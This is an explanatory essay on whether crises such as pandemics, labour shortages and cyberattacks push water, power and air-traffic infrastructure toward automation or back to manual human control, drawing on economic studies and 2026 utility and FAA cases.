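# Which crises push critical infrastructure toward automation and which push it back to manual human control

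## How infrastructure is run by machines and by people

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and organisations that provide water, electricity, transport, communications and other services a society cannot go without for long. Machines do most of the minute-to-minute work, while people supervise, make repairs and take over when something goes wrong. An emergency can shift this division of work in either direction. A pandemic may keep a water plant's staff at home sick while its pumps and computers still work, which makes a plant that needs fewer people attractive. A cyberattack may make the figures on the staff's screens unreliable, so that someone has to go to the pumps and check them in person.

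Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Ison and Brown (2020), in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) webinar *COVID-19 Planning and Response*, called secure remote access a key response for water utilities that could arrange it. After attackers had reached controllers at American water utilities over the internet, the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) urged utilities to take those controllers off the public internet and practise running equipment by hand. The two recommendations are compatible in principle, since the 2026 notice still allows remote access through a secure gateway, but a small utility has to divide its money and attention between them.

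### One well, one tank, one operator

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), OT is present in all sixteen sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure. A small water supply has most of the important parts of an OT system.

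Picture a town with a single well, a storage tank on a hill and one operator. Washington State Department of Health's *Drinking Water Tech Tips* (2008) describes the usual controls for such a system. Water leaves the tank by gravity as the town uses it. A sensor in the tank (a float switch, an electrode or a pressure transducer) tracks the level and signals a controller. In this town the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs a pump, valve or similar device by fixed rules. The rule here needs only two numbers, a start level and a higher stop level:

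- At or below the start level, run the pump.
- At or above the stop level, stop the pump.
- Anywhere between, leave the pump as it is.

The gap between the two levels keeps the pump from switching on and off every few minutes, which strains motors. Two further levels, one too high and one too low, set off alarms. In the Washington design, the chlorine pump plugs into an outlet that has power only while the controls are signaling the well pump to run, so disinfectant goes in whenever water does.

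So far nobody has had to do anything. Operators monitor and control distant equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), usually from a control room, though in a one-person utility that may be a laptop. A central computer collects readings from the PLC at set intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and displays them. The operator can use the same screen to change the start level or turn the pump on. *How hackers attack municipal water systems* (Akoto, 2026) compares a PLC to a household thermostat. In that comparison, SCADA is the phone app that shows the temperature and changes the setting.

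A PLC wired to its own level sensor will go on filling the tank after the link to the operator's screen fails, just as a thermostat works without its app. This may not hold when the tank and the well are far apart. At RiverSouth, a utility described in Wastewater Digest's *Complicated vs. Intuitive*, sensors in the tanks measure the levels and the system sends start and stop commands to remote wells. In such a layout, the communications link is part of the control loop, so losing it can stop the automatic filling as well as the monitoring.

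The operator can step in at several depths, and each one takes over a different part of the work.

| How the pump is running | Sensing the tank level | Deciding | Acting on the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | Sensor | PLC, from the start and stop levels | PLC |
| On command from the screen | Sensor, by way of the display | Operator | PLC, on the operator's order |
| By the switch at the pump, with the display still working | Sensor, by way of the display | Operator | Operator |
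| By the switch at the pump, with no live data | Operator, from gauges and the tank itself | Operator, with paper and judgement | Operator |

An operator who turns on a pump from a screen makes the decision but still depends on machines to measure the level and carry out the command. The sensor's reading and the operator's command both pass through a programmable logic controller (PLC). Someone who can alter what the PLC reports or does can mislead even a careful operator or override their commands.

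The switch at the pump usually has three positions, Hand, Off and Auto. In Auto, the pump follows the PLC. In Off, it does not run, whatever command is sent from the control screen. *Tank and Well*, a product page from Mission Communications, which sells remote pump controls, lists an operator's lockout at this switch among the reasons a pump may fail to start on command. The system can then send an alarm. In Hand, with the usual hard-wired switch, the pump runs regardless of the level in the tank. A corrupted PLC can no longer control it, but the automatic rule that would stop it when the tank is full no longer applies either. The operator has to prevent an overflow and check that chlorine is still going in, because the signal that normally switches the water and chlorine pumps together is out of use.

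Without live data, the operator must also take the sensor's readings by hand. The operator can read the pressure gauge, flow meter and pump-hour counter on site, then calculate how long the tank will take to fill or empty. Suppose the tank has room for 30,000 gallons, the pump delivers 250 gallons a minute and the town is drawing 50. The tank gains 200 gallons a minute and fills in two and a half hours. If the town's draw falls to 10 gallons a minute at night, the tank fills in 125 minutes, and it will overflow if the operator relies on the first estimate. With the pump off and 60,000 gallons in the tank, a draw of 50 gallons a minute would empty it in 20 hours. One person can manage this for one tank, but with a dozen tanks the driving alone might fill the day.

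Those twenty hours come from the tank, and such storage is a large part of why people can run a water system by hand. Marbleton, Wyoming, where Brown is public works director, has 1,094 residents and tanks that hold about 700,000 gallons. That is about 640 gallons per person, enough for days of household use. Electricity grids hold far less in reserve relative to what flows through them, so their operators have less time to respond.

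### Manual operation and the three outcomes

Manual operation means that people run equipment by hand on site, or use paper and judgement to do what a control system normally does. The last row of the table is fully manual, and the row above it is partly manual. Sending a command from a screen does not count as manual operation. NIST's handbook recommends designing systems to step down in stages, from normal operation with full automation, to emergency operation with operators more involved, to manual operation with no automation.

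A human chokepoint is a step in running a physical system that cannot be completed unless a person acts, even when everything is working. The Washington guide lists one among its common controls, a manual switch that moves the system from mains power to an emergency generator. The generator cannot power the well until someone throws that switch. Chokepoints like this often exist only because an automatic switch costs more.

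After a crisis has pushed people back to the valves, three different things may remain:

- Temporary reversion is a return to manual operation that ends when the automatic system is restored.
- Manual fallback is a maintained ability to run a system by hand, with the equipment, staff and practice that this takes.
- A required human step is a human chokepoint that a law, rule or standing policy demands in normal operation too.

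Within days of the July 2026 attacks in the United States, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) reported "sustained manual operations" at affected utilities. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, by CISA, the FBI, the EPA and the Department of Energy, recommends that operators practise running their systems manually and routinely test the plans and standby systems they would rely on. This advice is not binding. The law sometimes requires equipment for manual operation. A New Hampshire rule requires pump controls in the water systems it covers to have a manual on/off switch, though the rule as worded does not require anyone to use it.

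*Automatic Equipment*, an Illinois Pollution Control Board rule on public water supplies, allows equipment to shut down a treatment process automatically, provided that the restart is manual. This makes sense if stopping is usually safe and restarting could send badly treated water to the town. The regulator required a person only where it saw a hazard, so plants that treat only groundwater, in processes not exposed to contamination, must be allowed to start automatically.

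A severe attack can lead to emergency hand operation, a maintained skill in running by hand, or a rule requiring human involvement, and each can occur without the others. A utility may get through a week of hand operation because two people near retirement remember the old valves. If it then restores the computers and lets both retire, it has no manual fallback. Another utility may start annual drills after seeing its neighbour's trouble and never need them. A rule can also exist without the ability to run by hand. For example, a policy may require a person to approve every restart from a control-room screen, which is no help if the screen stops working.

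Reversion to manual control, manual fallback and required human steps do not always occur together, partly because they impose different burdens. Reversion requires overtime during an emergency, when few people object to it. Fallback requires training and spare equipment every year, even in years without an emergency. A required step delays ordinary operations every time, which gives its opponents a continuing reason to object.

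### Four things a crisis can take away

How a crisis changes the division of work between people and machines should depend on which of four things it removes: workers, time to react, trustworthy control, and power or communications.

A labour shock is a sudden fall in the number of available workers, caused by disease, war, migration or policy. In planning material from 2010, EPA estimated that absenteeism in a severe pandemic could reach 40%. A percentage is a poor measure for very small utilities. Marbleton had three licensed water operators for seven wells in 2020, and Brown's first listed worry was that all three would fall sick at the same time. Utilities can respond to a labour shock without adding machines or remote control, even though a shortage of workers ought to favour both. Marbleton's listed response was to keep its workers on separate schedules, contract out some jobs and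 contact the nearest towns.

Even a fully staffed facility can have too little time to react, and more staff would not help. According to NIST, control loops run on cycles of milliseconds to minutes, and NIST accepts in its handbook that automatic controllers may be necessary where people cannot reliably keep up. The pressure toward automation should be strongest in these cases. However, according to the same handbook, human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations, so a person may still supervise the fast loop without operating it.

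Operators can lose reliable control in two ways. Readings can stop arriving or commands can stop working, which NIST calls loss of view and loss of control. Operators can also receive false readings, which is worse because they may not know to check the equipment. In a joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA and five other federal bodies reported that intruders had manipulated the data on operators' displays and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so that equipment could enter unsafe conditions without warning. Either kind of loss should send staff to the equipment, as happened in Ukraine in December 2015, but how much they can do there varies. The FBI and EPA found that the damage in the July 2026 attacks depended partly on whether the programmable logic controller controlled equipment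 or only monitored it, and on whether the utility could switch to manual control.

Losing power or communications can push infrastructure toward either automation or manual control. Without communications, a self-contained PLC may keep running on its own, or crews may have to visit every site. Without power, the pump stops whether its switch is set to Hand or Auto, and pumping by hand is not practical at wells like Marbleton's, which are up to 1,100 feet deep. People can still start generators and find fuel. Afterwards, the utility may train more staff to do this, or it may buy a switch that starts the generators automatically.

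These four losses are a way of sorting cases, and the expected directions are guesses until evidence supports them. The scheme would look doubtful if, for instance, utilities short of workers mostly relied on neighbours and retirees and never automated afterwards, or if operators who had stopped trusting one control system regularly replaced it with a more automatic one.

Real emergencies also tend to disrupt more than one thing that infrastructure depends on. EPA's pandemic checklist for water utilities lists both staff shortages and disrupted chemical supplies. NIST describes a chain of events in which a microwave link fails and leaves a power grid's control system unable to monitor the grid, a large generating unit goes offline, and the resulting blackout reaches water treatment plants whose own controls had not failed.

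A cyberattack can also create a labour shortage, without making anyone ill. The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, and Akoto points out that many utilities have small staffs who rely on remote connections to watch distant pumps and tanks. According to a guide for small systems hosted by West Virginia University, SCADA typically pays for itself in a short time, largely through savings on labour and vehicles. A utility that disconnects SCADA has to replace that labour and those vehicles the same day, because its staff was only large enough for the automated system.

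### The first hours and the following years

The direction of change can also depend on the timescale. In the first hours of an attack, a utility that distrusts its controllers sends out crews to operate equipment by hand. It may also isolate its control systems, deliberately cutting them off from all other networks while the service keeps running. Over the following years it decides what to buy, and those purchases may favor automation. By late August 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) was reporting growing support for stricter oversight of water utilities and more money for them. That money could pay for hand-operation drills or, just as easily, for the firewalls, secure gateways and replacements for outdated devices that the FBI and EPA also recommend, which would make the utility more secure but leave it as automated as before.

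A labour shock can run in the opposite order, with manual work increasing first and automation following later. A town whose operators are sick cannot design, buy and install a control system within the week. It copes with the people and machines it has, perhaps with more manual work than usual because the maintenance contractor is ill too. If the town does automate, it does so in a later budget, after the sick have recovered, and justifies the spending by the memory of the shortage or the fear of another.

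## How a shortage of workers favours automation

A town that thinks of automating after an epidemic is comparing two yearly bills, one for a machine and one for the people who would otherwise do the work. Each bill needs an allowance for the years in which things go wrong. The machine is the cheaper choice when

K + R + aA < W + qL

On the machine's side:

- K is the yearly capital charge, the purchase price spread over the machine's life, with interest.
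- R is the yearly running cost, including power, maintenance and the staff who look after the machine.
- a is the chance in any one year that the machine fails badly or that someone corrupts it, and A is the loss if that happens.

On the people's side:

- W is the yearly wage bill for the workers whom the machine would replace.
- q is the chance in any one year that too few of them are available to keep the service going, and L is the loss if that happens.

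The expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size, so a 1% annual chance of losing $2 million counts as $20,000 a year. The figures in the table are invented. K is $150,000, R is $30,000, W is $160,000, A is $2 million and L is $1 million. Only the two chances change.

| Situation | q | a | People (W + qL) | Machine (K + R + aA) | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 2% | 1% | $180,000 | $200,000 | People |
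| Pandemic | 10% | 1% | $260,000 | $200,000 | Machine |
| Pandemic over, cyberattacks common | 2% | 10% | $180,000 | $380,000 | People |

The machine becomes the better choice once q passes 4%. A shortage can also favour the machine by raising pay. If employers bid against each other for the remaining workers, W rises, and here an increase of more than 12.5% is enough to favour the machine even with q still at 2%.

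The comparison changes when the buyer looks past the current year, because the capital charge runs for the whole life of the machine. In a pandemic year the machine saves $60,000, and in an ordinary year it costs $20,000 more than people would. One pandemic year therefore pays for three ordinary ones. Over a ten-year life, the machine comes out ahead only if at least three of the years are pandemic years. A brief shortage, however severe, may not justify the purchase unless the buyer expects more of them. (All this applies to a machine nobody has bought yet. Once the money is spent, the calculation is different.)

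The inequality also leaves out some practical factors. A pandemic can keep repair technicians at home as well as operators, which raises a along with q. In the pandemic row, a rise in a from 1% to 4% would eliminate the machine's advantage. An owner who could not survive a loss of $1 million would also pay more than qL to avoid that risk.

### Farms that lost their workers

The best evidence that labour shortages lead employers to adopt machines comes from farming, where two sudden losses of workers hit some places much harder than others.

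On December 31, 1964, the United States ended the bracero agreements, under which nearly half a million Mexican workers a year had come for seasonal farm jobs. The government expected farm pay to rise for Americans. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) used records of where the braceros had worked to test whether wages rose more after 1964 in the states that had lost more workers. In 1955, braceros made up more than a fifth of hired seasonal farm workers in six states, including California and Texas, while other states had few or none. Comparing wage changes between states, a method called difference-in-differences, removes trends that all the states shared.

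Wages did not rise more in the states that lost the most braceros. The economists' model predicted that wages in a typical state that had relied heavily on braceros would rise by about 12% if farmers kept the same methods, equipment and crops, or about 3% if they could use more of the kinds of equipment they already had. The data were inconsistent with both predictions. The states that lost the most braceros also did not hire noticeably more American seasonal workers.

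Tomato harvesting machines had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the harvest per worker, but few farmers had bought them. California growers adopted them rapidly as soon as the braceros were gone, while growers in Ohio, which the change did not affect, did not. Clemens and colleagues explain the flat wages with a model in which some farms use the old method and others the new one. When workers leave, more land switches to the machine, so the land still harvested by hand has no fewer workers per acre than before. In this model, a labour shortage can therefore lead farmers to automate without raising wages.

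No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops. The economists tracked six of these crops, and output of five fell sharply after 1964 and stayed down. The evidence on machines is thinner than the evidence on wages, and the economists call it suggestive. Representatives of the states that relied on braceros supported the programme to the end, which suggests that farm states did not let it lapse because machines were already on their way.

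The other case is the 1927 Mississippi flood, which also destroyed equipment. The river broke its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) uses data on 163 counties in four Southern states from 1900 to 1970 to compare flooded counties with similar unflooded ones in the same state. By 1930 the black share of the population in flooded counties had fallen by 14% relative to the others, and it did not recover. Many black families had left for good after the flood drove them into relief camps controlled by white planters, where guards beat people who tried to leave.

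Farmers mechanised long after the workers had left. By 1930 the value of farm equipment in flooded counties had only returned to its relative pre-flood level, though it was substantially higher by 1940. At first farmers replaced the mules and horses that had drowned. The flood added about one tractor for every hundred farms by 1930, four by 1940 and seventeen by 1954. A trade journal of November 1927 reported that equipment sellers were busy in the Delta within months of the flood, but in 1931 the state's agricultural service was still comparing five tractor plantations with five that used tenants.

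The later figures are harder to attribute to the flood, since the Depression, the New Deal and the mechanical cotton picker all arrived in between. However, Hornbeck and Naidu found that counties near other large Southern rivers, which had not flooded, did not show the same changes.

The planters turned to tractors reluctantly, after losing the cheap labour that had made them not worth buying. They tried to force their workers back, and land prices did not jump as they would have if buyers had expected mechanised farms to be more profitable. In both cases the workers stayed away. A farmer buying a harvester in 1965 had no reason to expect the braceros back the next summer, so he did not have to worry that the shortage would soon end. The machines available probably explain much of the difference in speed. The tomato harvester could do the braceros' job, whereas the tractors of 1927 could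 plough and haul but not pick cotton, so planters still needed many workers at harvest.

### Robots after earlier pandemics

Worker shortages in a pandemic are usually temporary, so pandemics are a harder test of whether shortages lead to automation. *Pandemics and Automation*, published in January 2021 by two International Monetary Fund economists, was the study most often cited for the view that Covid-19 would speed up automation. It covered SARS in 2003, H1N1 influenza in 2009, MERS in 2012 and Ebola in 2014. Saadi Sedik and Yoo (2021) used data on robot installations in 18 industries and 40 economies to estimate how many more robots an industry installed after a pandemic reached its country than it otherwise would have.

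Pandemics had no effect on robot installations in the year they occurred, and the effect a year later was too small to distinguish from zero. By the second year, industries had installed about 0.35 more robots per 1,000 employees, and by the fourth about 0.7. That four-year total is slightly less than the 0.8 robots per 1,000 employees that the average industry in the sample installed in a single year. The effect was clear only for pandemics that were severe or came with a sharp economic downturn.

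Saadi Sedik and Yoo give two reasons. The first is that firms reorganise after any large shock. The second is that robots do not fall ill, so they are a hedge against the next outbreak. This second reason is the q term of the inequality, and it is hard to see in some of these episodes. The countries that the study counts as affected by Ebola are Spain, Britain, Italy and the United States, which had at most a handful of cases and no shortage of workers because of them. H1N1, which accounts for more than half of the pandemic observations, arrived in 2009, during the global financial crisis. The economists controlled for recessions and found similar results. When they left H1N1 out, the effect was similar in size but the estimates were less precise. The study is reasonable evidence that robot purchases rise some years after a bad shock, but weak evidence that absent workers are the reason.

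### Whether the surge came after Covid-19

*“Forced Automation” by COVID-19?* (Ding and Saenz Molina, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study, sorted occupations by an existing estimate of how likely machines were to be able to do them. Between January and April 2020, US employment fell by 21.9% in the occupations most open to automation and by 10.6% in the rest, which looked like the start of a wave of automation. By August the gap had narrowed from 11.3 percentage points to 4.2, or about 2.6 million jobs.

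These figures show who lost work but not whether a machine took it over, as Ding and Saenz Molina acknowledge. Waiters count as automatable, for example, but in April 2020 they were out of work because restaurants had closed. Comparing jobs with similar exposure to the virus deals with part of this problem, and among jobs that people could not do from home, a gap of 5.7 points remained in August. The economists' better reason for concern was the recession of 2007 to 2009. Employment in automatable occupations was only 1% higher in 2018 than in 2007, compared with 11% higher for other occupations.

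Purchases of machines are a more direct measure, and they did not surge in 2020. US imports of industrial robots fell by less than 3%, from $443 million in 2019 to $431 million in 2020, according to the news site Opportimes (2025). *Kawasaki has heavy lifting to do, Yaskawa passes pandemic trough*, from the trade-data firm Panjiva, reports that imports were up slightly in the first half of the year and up 6.2% in July, so if both sources counted the same goods, the fall came late in the year. Worldwide, robot installations fell 2%, while sales in China rose 19%, according to preliminary figures in Manufacturing AUTOMATION (2021).

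North American companies ordered fewer robots when the pandemic emergency was at its sharpest in 2020, and more once they could see a way past it. Orders for the whole year rose 3.5% to 31,044 (The Robot Report, *Robot orders up 3.5% as non-automotive sales surged*, 2021). But orders in the last quarter were 63.6% higher than a year earlier, which implies that orders over the first nine months were down by about 12%. The full-year rise also followed a weak 2019, when US robot shipments dropped by more than 16%. *U.S. companies cut back on installing robots in 2019* (Aeppel, 2020) attributes that drop to trade wars and weak demand.

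One reason is that machines are hard to install in an emergency, as in the town with sick operators. A large automated line needs engineers on site, changes to the building and weeks of testing. In *Working With Robots in a Post-Pandemic World*, Beane and Brynjolfsson (2020) examined the common prediction that Covid-19 would bring massive growth in robots. UC Santa Barbara, where Beane teaches, reported that they had by then sampled more than twenty companies and found no such growth. According to the university's *Robots Won't Replace Us Just Yet* (2020), they argued that most companies that automate on a grand scale are likely to fail and that small ready-made purchases are wiser. In an article from the university institute Stanford HAI, Beane gave the example of an automatic bagger for warehouses that packs 1,200 items an hour. Unlike most machines, it arrives on a few pallets and can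 be running within 24 hours.

Falling demand is the other reason. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the plant in the table loses 40% of its business during the pandemic, and that every cost except the capital charge shrinks in proportion. People now cost $96,000 in wages and $60,000 in expected loss, or $156,000 in all. The machine costs $150,000 in capital, $18,000 to run and $12,000 in expected loss, or $180,000 in all. People are cheaper again, even though q is still 10%, because the employer can reduce the wage bill but not the capital charge.

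The fullest check on the prediction is a survey of 3,003 German workplaces, reported in *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis* (Arntz, Böhm and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked, mostly in 2022, what new technology each workplace had bought since 2016, when it was bought, and whether the pandemic was the reason. Before Covid-19, about 3% of firms a year made their main investment in the newest kind of production equipment. During the pandemic that fell to 0.5%, and almost none of those firms named the pandemic as their reason. For office technology, the rate fell from over 6% a year to 3.6%, and about half of the remaining investment was because of the pandemic, much of it to let people work remotely. German firms lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of normal progress in adopting technology. Firms that invested during the pandemic did not have more ambitious plans for the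 next five years than the others, so there was no sign of a delayed wave of adoption.

Arntz and colleagues counted only equipment that controls itself and connects fully to the firm's central computers. They put conventional industrial robots in an older category, so a factory that bought some in 2021 to cover for sick workers might not appear in their survey as an investor. The trade magazine Automation World asked about robots directly in its own survey. *Robotics Adoption Survey Finds Ups, Downs, and a Few Surprises* reports that 75.6% of respondents said the pandemic had not driven any purchases.

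In *COVID-19, Migrants, and Automation in China*, Jiang and Li studied what happened when lockdowns and travel controls kept rural migrants from the factories that relied on them. The share of people in a national survey who had worked away from their home town fell from 26.7% in 2018 to 12.2% in 2020, and had barely recovered by 2022. Across some 2,200 counties, more robot patents were filed afterwards in those that had depended more on migrants, with no matching change in other patents. The effect was modest in 2021 and much larger from 2022. It appeared only where local labour markets were already tight, so factories could not replace the missing migrants with local workers.

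A county that files more patents has not necessarily installed any new machines, but robot installations in China also nearly doubled between 2019 and 2022. The inequality may explain why China and Germany diverged. Chinese factories faced sudden closures and travel bans for three years and could not tell when the next would come, so a high q was no longer a one-year event. German employers received subsidies for keeping staff on short hours and could expect most of their workers back. Jiang and Li cite the bracero case as a sudden shortage that did not lead employers to adopt machines, but the California tomato growers are evidence to the contrary.

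US robot imports did rise later, to $510 million in 2021 and $616 million in 2024, according to Opportimes. The timing fits the two-year lag in the IMF study, but it fits at least as well with the shortage of applicants after the reopening, when quits reached a record and employers raised pay. In a survey of finance chiefs reported in the Richmond Fed's *The Impact of Automation on Firm Performance and Expectations* (2024), firms whose wage bills had grown faster in 2023 were more likely to have automated. This is loose evidence about pay, because a wage bill also grows when a firm hires. Over 85% of the surveyed firms that automated did so partly to save money. Before the pandemic, between 2014 and 2018, plants short of labour were also more likely to adopt robots later on, according to *Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2023). A lasting difficulty in hiring seems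 to encourage automation more than a few months of mass sickness does.

### From farms and factories to utilities

The work left to automate at a water or power utility differs from that on a tomato farm. In the small water system described earlier, a controller already runs the pump, and the operator handles repairs, sampling and site visits. No machine on the market can fully do these jobs, which makes them more like picking strawberries than harvesting tomatoes for canning. The bracero evidence suggests that a labour shortage reduces output when no such machine exists. A utility can hardly supply less water because its staff are sick, so it has to find other people or let some of the work wait.

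Studies that count robots provide little evidence either way about utilities. In the data behind the IMF study, American carmakers had about 116 robots per 1,000 employees in 2014, while the figure for the energy industry rounds to zero. This is partly because an industrial robot is defined as a reprogrammable arm or similar device that moves along three or more axes. The count excludes machines built for a single purpose, so a utility could put automatic controls on every pump and valve it owns without adding to it.

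The German finding about remote work may carry over better. Remote access lets a healthy operator in quarantine keep working, so it lowers q without replacing anyone. If it costs $10,000 a year and brings q back down to 2% in the pandemic row of the table, people cost $190,000, less than the machine's $200,000. Remote access can also be ready sooner than a rebuilt plant. But it adds a risk of attack to the people's side of the inequality, which had none before.

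Toll collection is the closest these studies come to an infrastructure case. Ding and Saenz Molina report that the Pennsylvania Turnpike switched to cashless tolling in response to Covid-19 and decided in June 2020 to lay off 500 toll collectors permanently. The change was quick because cashless tolling was a known technology, and because a failure loses the road's owner some revenue but leaves the road open. At a treatment plant, A may include sick customers and L may include a town without water. When both losses are that large, small changes in a and q matter more than wages, and a utility has little data for estimating a or q.

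Automation that saves a salary can also leave a very small utility more exposed to the next shortage of workers, unless it reduces how often someone has to be on site. In a severe pandemic, with the 40% absence rate from EPA's planning material, a utility's three operators would all be out on 6.4% of days if their absences were independent. If the utility bought a machine and let one operator go, but still needed a person on hand for repairs, both remaining operators would be out on 16% of days. Both figures would probably be higher in practice, since colleagues infect each other.

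## What infrastructure operators did when staff ran short

Automation can relieve a short-staffed control room in three ways. It can take over support work, such as drawing up rosters or forecasting demand, and leave the operating decisions to people. It can let one person monitor and control more sites remotely. Or it can make an operating decision itself, so that the decision no longer depends on a person being available. These have very different effects on staffing. For example, a utility that buys rostering software still needs a qualified person at every desk. An employer can also keep its existing level of automation and spend the money on protecting, paying or training people.

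### Grid control rooms in 2020

The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) runs the state's electricity grid from a control room staffed around the clock. In March 2020 it had no easy way to replace its operators if they fell ill. In Greentech Media's *New York's Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*, operations manager Jon Sawyer explained that the job takes months of training on software that shows tens of thousands of data points, updated every six seconds.

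NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) reports that 37 volunteers began living at work on March 23, 2020, and stayed about eight weeks. They were 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers, and all had first tested negative for COVID-19. They slept in trailers at two control centres 15 miles apart. Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running* reports twelve-hour shifts with seven people on duty at a time. One group worked nights at the main centre and the other worked days at the backup centre, so an infection in one group would not necessarily have reached the other.

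NYISO's account doesn't include the cost. Housing 37 people for eight weeks comes to 2,072 person-nights. At an assumed $500 per person per night for a trailer, meals and cleaning, the bill would be about $1 million, before any extra pay. This spending lowered q in the earlier inequality, the chance that too few workers are available, for those weeks.

The account mentions no control task that NYISO automated as a result, then or in the six years since, but it is a commemorative interview with two operators, so the omission is weak evidence about later purchases. Automation would have been a poor answer that spring. Computers already collected the data, and the operators' job was to judge it. Sawyer described looking for abnormalities while keeping a plan ready for the next worst thing that could happen. Conditions on the grid were also unusual. With offices closed, daytime demand fell to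 levels that one supervisor with more than twenty years' experience had never seen, and operators who were used to managing high demand had to stop voltages from rising too far. An automatic system designed around earlier years would have faced the same unfamiliar conditions, and NYISO would have had no time to test it.

Other grid operators also tried to keep their staff healthy. PJM Interconnection, which covers 13 states and the District of Columbia, moved to two twelve-hour shifts, gave control-room staff their own entrances and ended face-to-face handovers, according to Power Magazine. California's grid operator isolated its critical employees. In December 2020 the New York Power Authority, a separate public utility, had its transmission operators live on site for several weeks, as Kessler (2020) announced in *NYPA Statement*.

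These measures were precautions against a labour shock, and the control rooms did not have to run with most of their operators sick. They therefore show what managers chose when they feared a shortage, but are weaker evidence of what managers would do during one. When NYISO's operators went home, it left their housing trailers in place, at least for a while, for a possible second wave, according to Karlin (2020), in *Isolated during pandemic's peak, power grid workers going home*.

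### A shortage that lasted for years

Housing staff in trailers for eight weeks does not solve a shortage that lasts a decade. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had about 11,000 fully certified controllers in April 2026, about 12% short of its target of 12,563, according to its *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. Another 4,000 people were in training, but about 1,000 of them were experienced controllers requalifying after moving to a new facility.

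Staffing varies widely between facilities, which the national total does not show. In September 2025, the facility that guides aircraft approaching New York had 112 certified controllers for a target of 160, while the one at Reading, Pennsylvania, had 17 for a target of 11. Reading's extra controllers cannot quickly fill the vacancies in New York.

The FAA also reduced the shortage by lowering its staffing target. In its two previous plans, the agency had forecast a need for 14,633 controllers (Tuquero, 2026, *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?*). It uses a multiplier to allow for leave, training and other time away from traffic, and in 2026 it lowered this multiplier from 2.14 to 1.87. If the target is proportional to the multiplier, this change alone lowers it to about 12,800, which accounts for nearly all of the cut. Against the old target, the FAA would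 have been about 3,600 controllers short in April, instead of about 1,600.

The shortage of air traffic controllers has several causes. The FAA missed its hiring targets by 1,362 people between 2013 and 2015. A government shutdown in 2019 and then Covid-19 interrupted hiring and training. An epidemic can leave a control room short of staff years later because people who would have started training during it did not.

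The FAA has responded mostly by trying to hire and keep more controllers. It hired 2,028 trainees in fiscal 2025, the most since 2008, and raised starting pay at its academy by nearly 30%. It also paid almost 400 controllers and supervisors a total of about $12.3 million to delay retirement. Spending more can help only to a limited extent, because median pay is already $148,000 and the FAA can hire only US citizens, as John (2026) notes in *'One of the highest-stress occupations'*.

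Training limits the number of controllers more than recruitment does. Recruits take two or three years to qualify at a facility, and many never do. The FAA plans to hire 6,900 people in the three fiscal years to September 2028. It expects the number of certified controllers to grow by only about 600 in that time, to 11,312, which would still be 10% below the reduced target. In the meantime, controllers work more overtime, which cost $259 million in 2025, up from $140 million in 2019.

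### What made air traffic modernisation urgent

The FAA has been short of air traffic controllers for years and is now spending heavily on new systems. But the events that led to the funding had more to do with safety and old equipment than with staffing, so the case offers little support for the idea that staff shortages push operators toward automation.

Hurt (2026), in *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, traces the $12.5 billion overhaul of US airspace systems to outrage over the January 2025 midair collision near Washington, which drew attention to floppy disks and paper flight records. The FAA had judged 105 of its 138 air traffic systems unsustainable or potentially unsustainable, a finding that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) first reported in 2024 and repeated in *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026). A 43-day government shutdown that began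 in October 2025 worsened the staff shortage because some recruits turned down jobs and some trainees left.

The largest disruption came on November 13, 2026, when the FAA stopped flights from taking off across the country. A technician had installed a new router on a faulty fibre line in El Dorado, Arkansas, and the router flooded the FAA's network with messages. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). The fault arose during the upgrade itself and had nothing to do with a shortage of controllers. Controllers still had to land about 3,500 aircraft while their screens and radios cut in and out. They landed all of them safely, union president Nick Daniels told Hurt (2026) in *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp*.

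The ground stop made an equipment failure visible, and within hours Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy raised his request for further modernisation money from $30 billion to $50 billion. Daniels pointed out that the earlier request contained nothing extra for controllers. The slow loss of controllers had mainly led to overtime and recruitment drives.

### What the new systems do

The table sets out the main parts of the modernisation, from GAO, Hurt and the FAA workforce plan.

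| System | What it does | Who decides | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 equipment | Replaces radios, radars, wiring, weather and training systems | Controllers, as before | Due by December 2028 |
| Electronic flight strips | Replace the paper strips that track flights | Controllers, as before | At 26 airports |
| SMART | Predicts congestion and suggests routes | FAA staff and airlines, who can refuse | In use in four regions |
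| Scheduling software | Would help plan controllers' shifts | Facility managers | Planned |
| Phase 2 automation | Would track aircraft and optimise traffic | FAA has not handed separation to software | No dates set |

SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories, is the part that uses artificial intelligence. It combines airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other data to find conflicts before flights depart. It suggests better routes to the FAA's command centre, which can forward them to local controllers. If the controllers accept a suggestion, it goes to the airline, which can also reject it. Delta told Hurt that FAA facilities around Atlanta had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. The eight refusals show that people were not approving everything, but not how carefully they checked the 50 they accepted.

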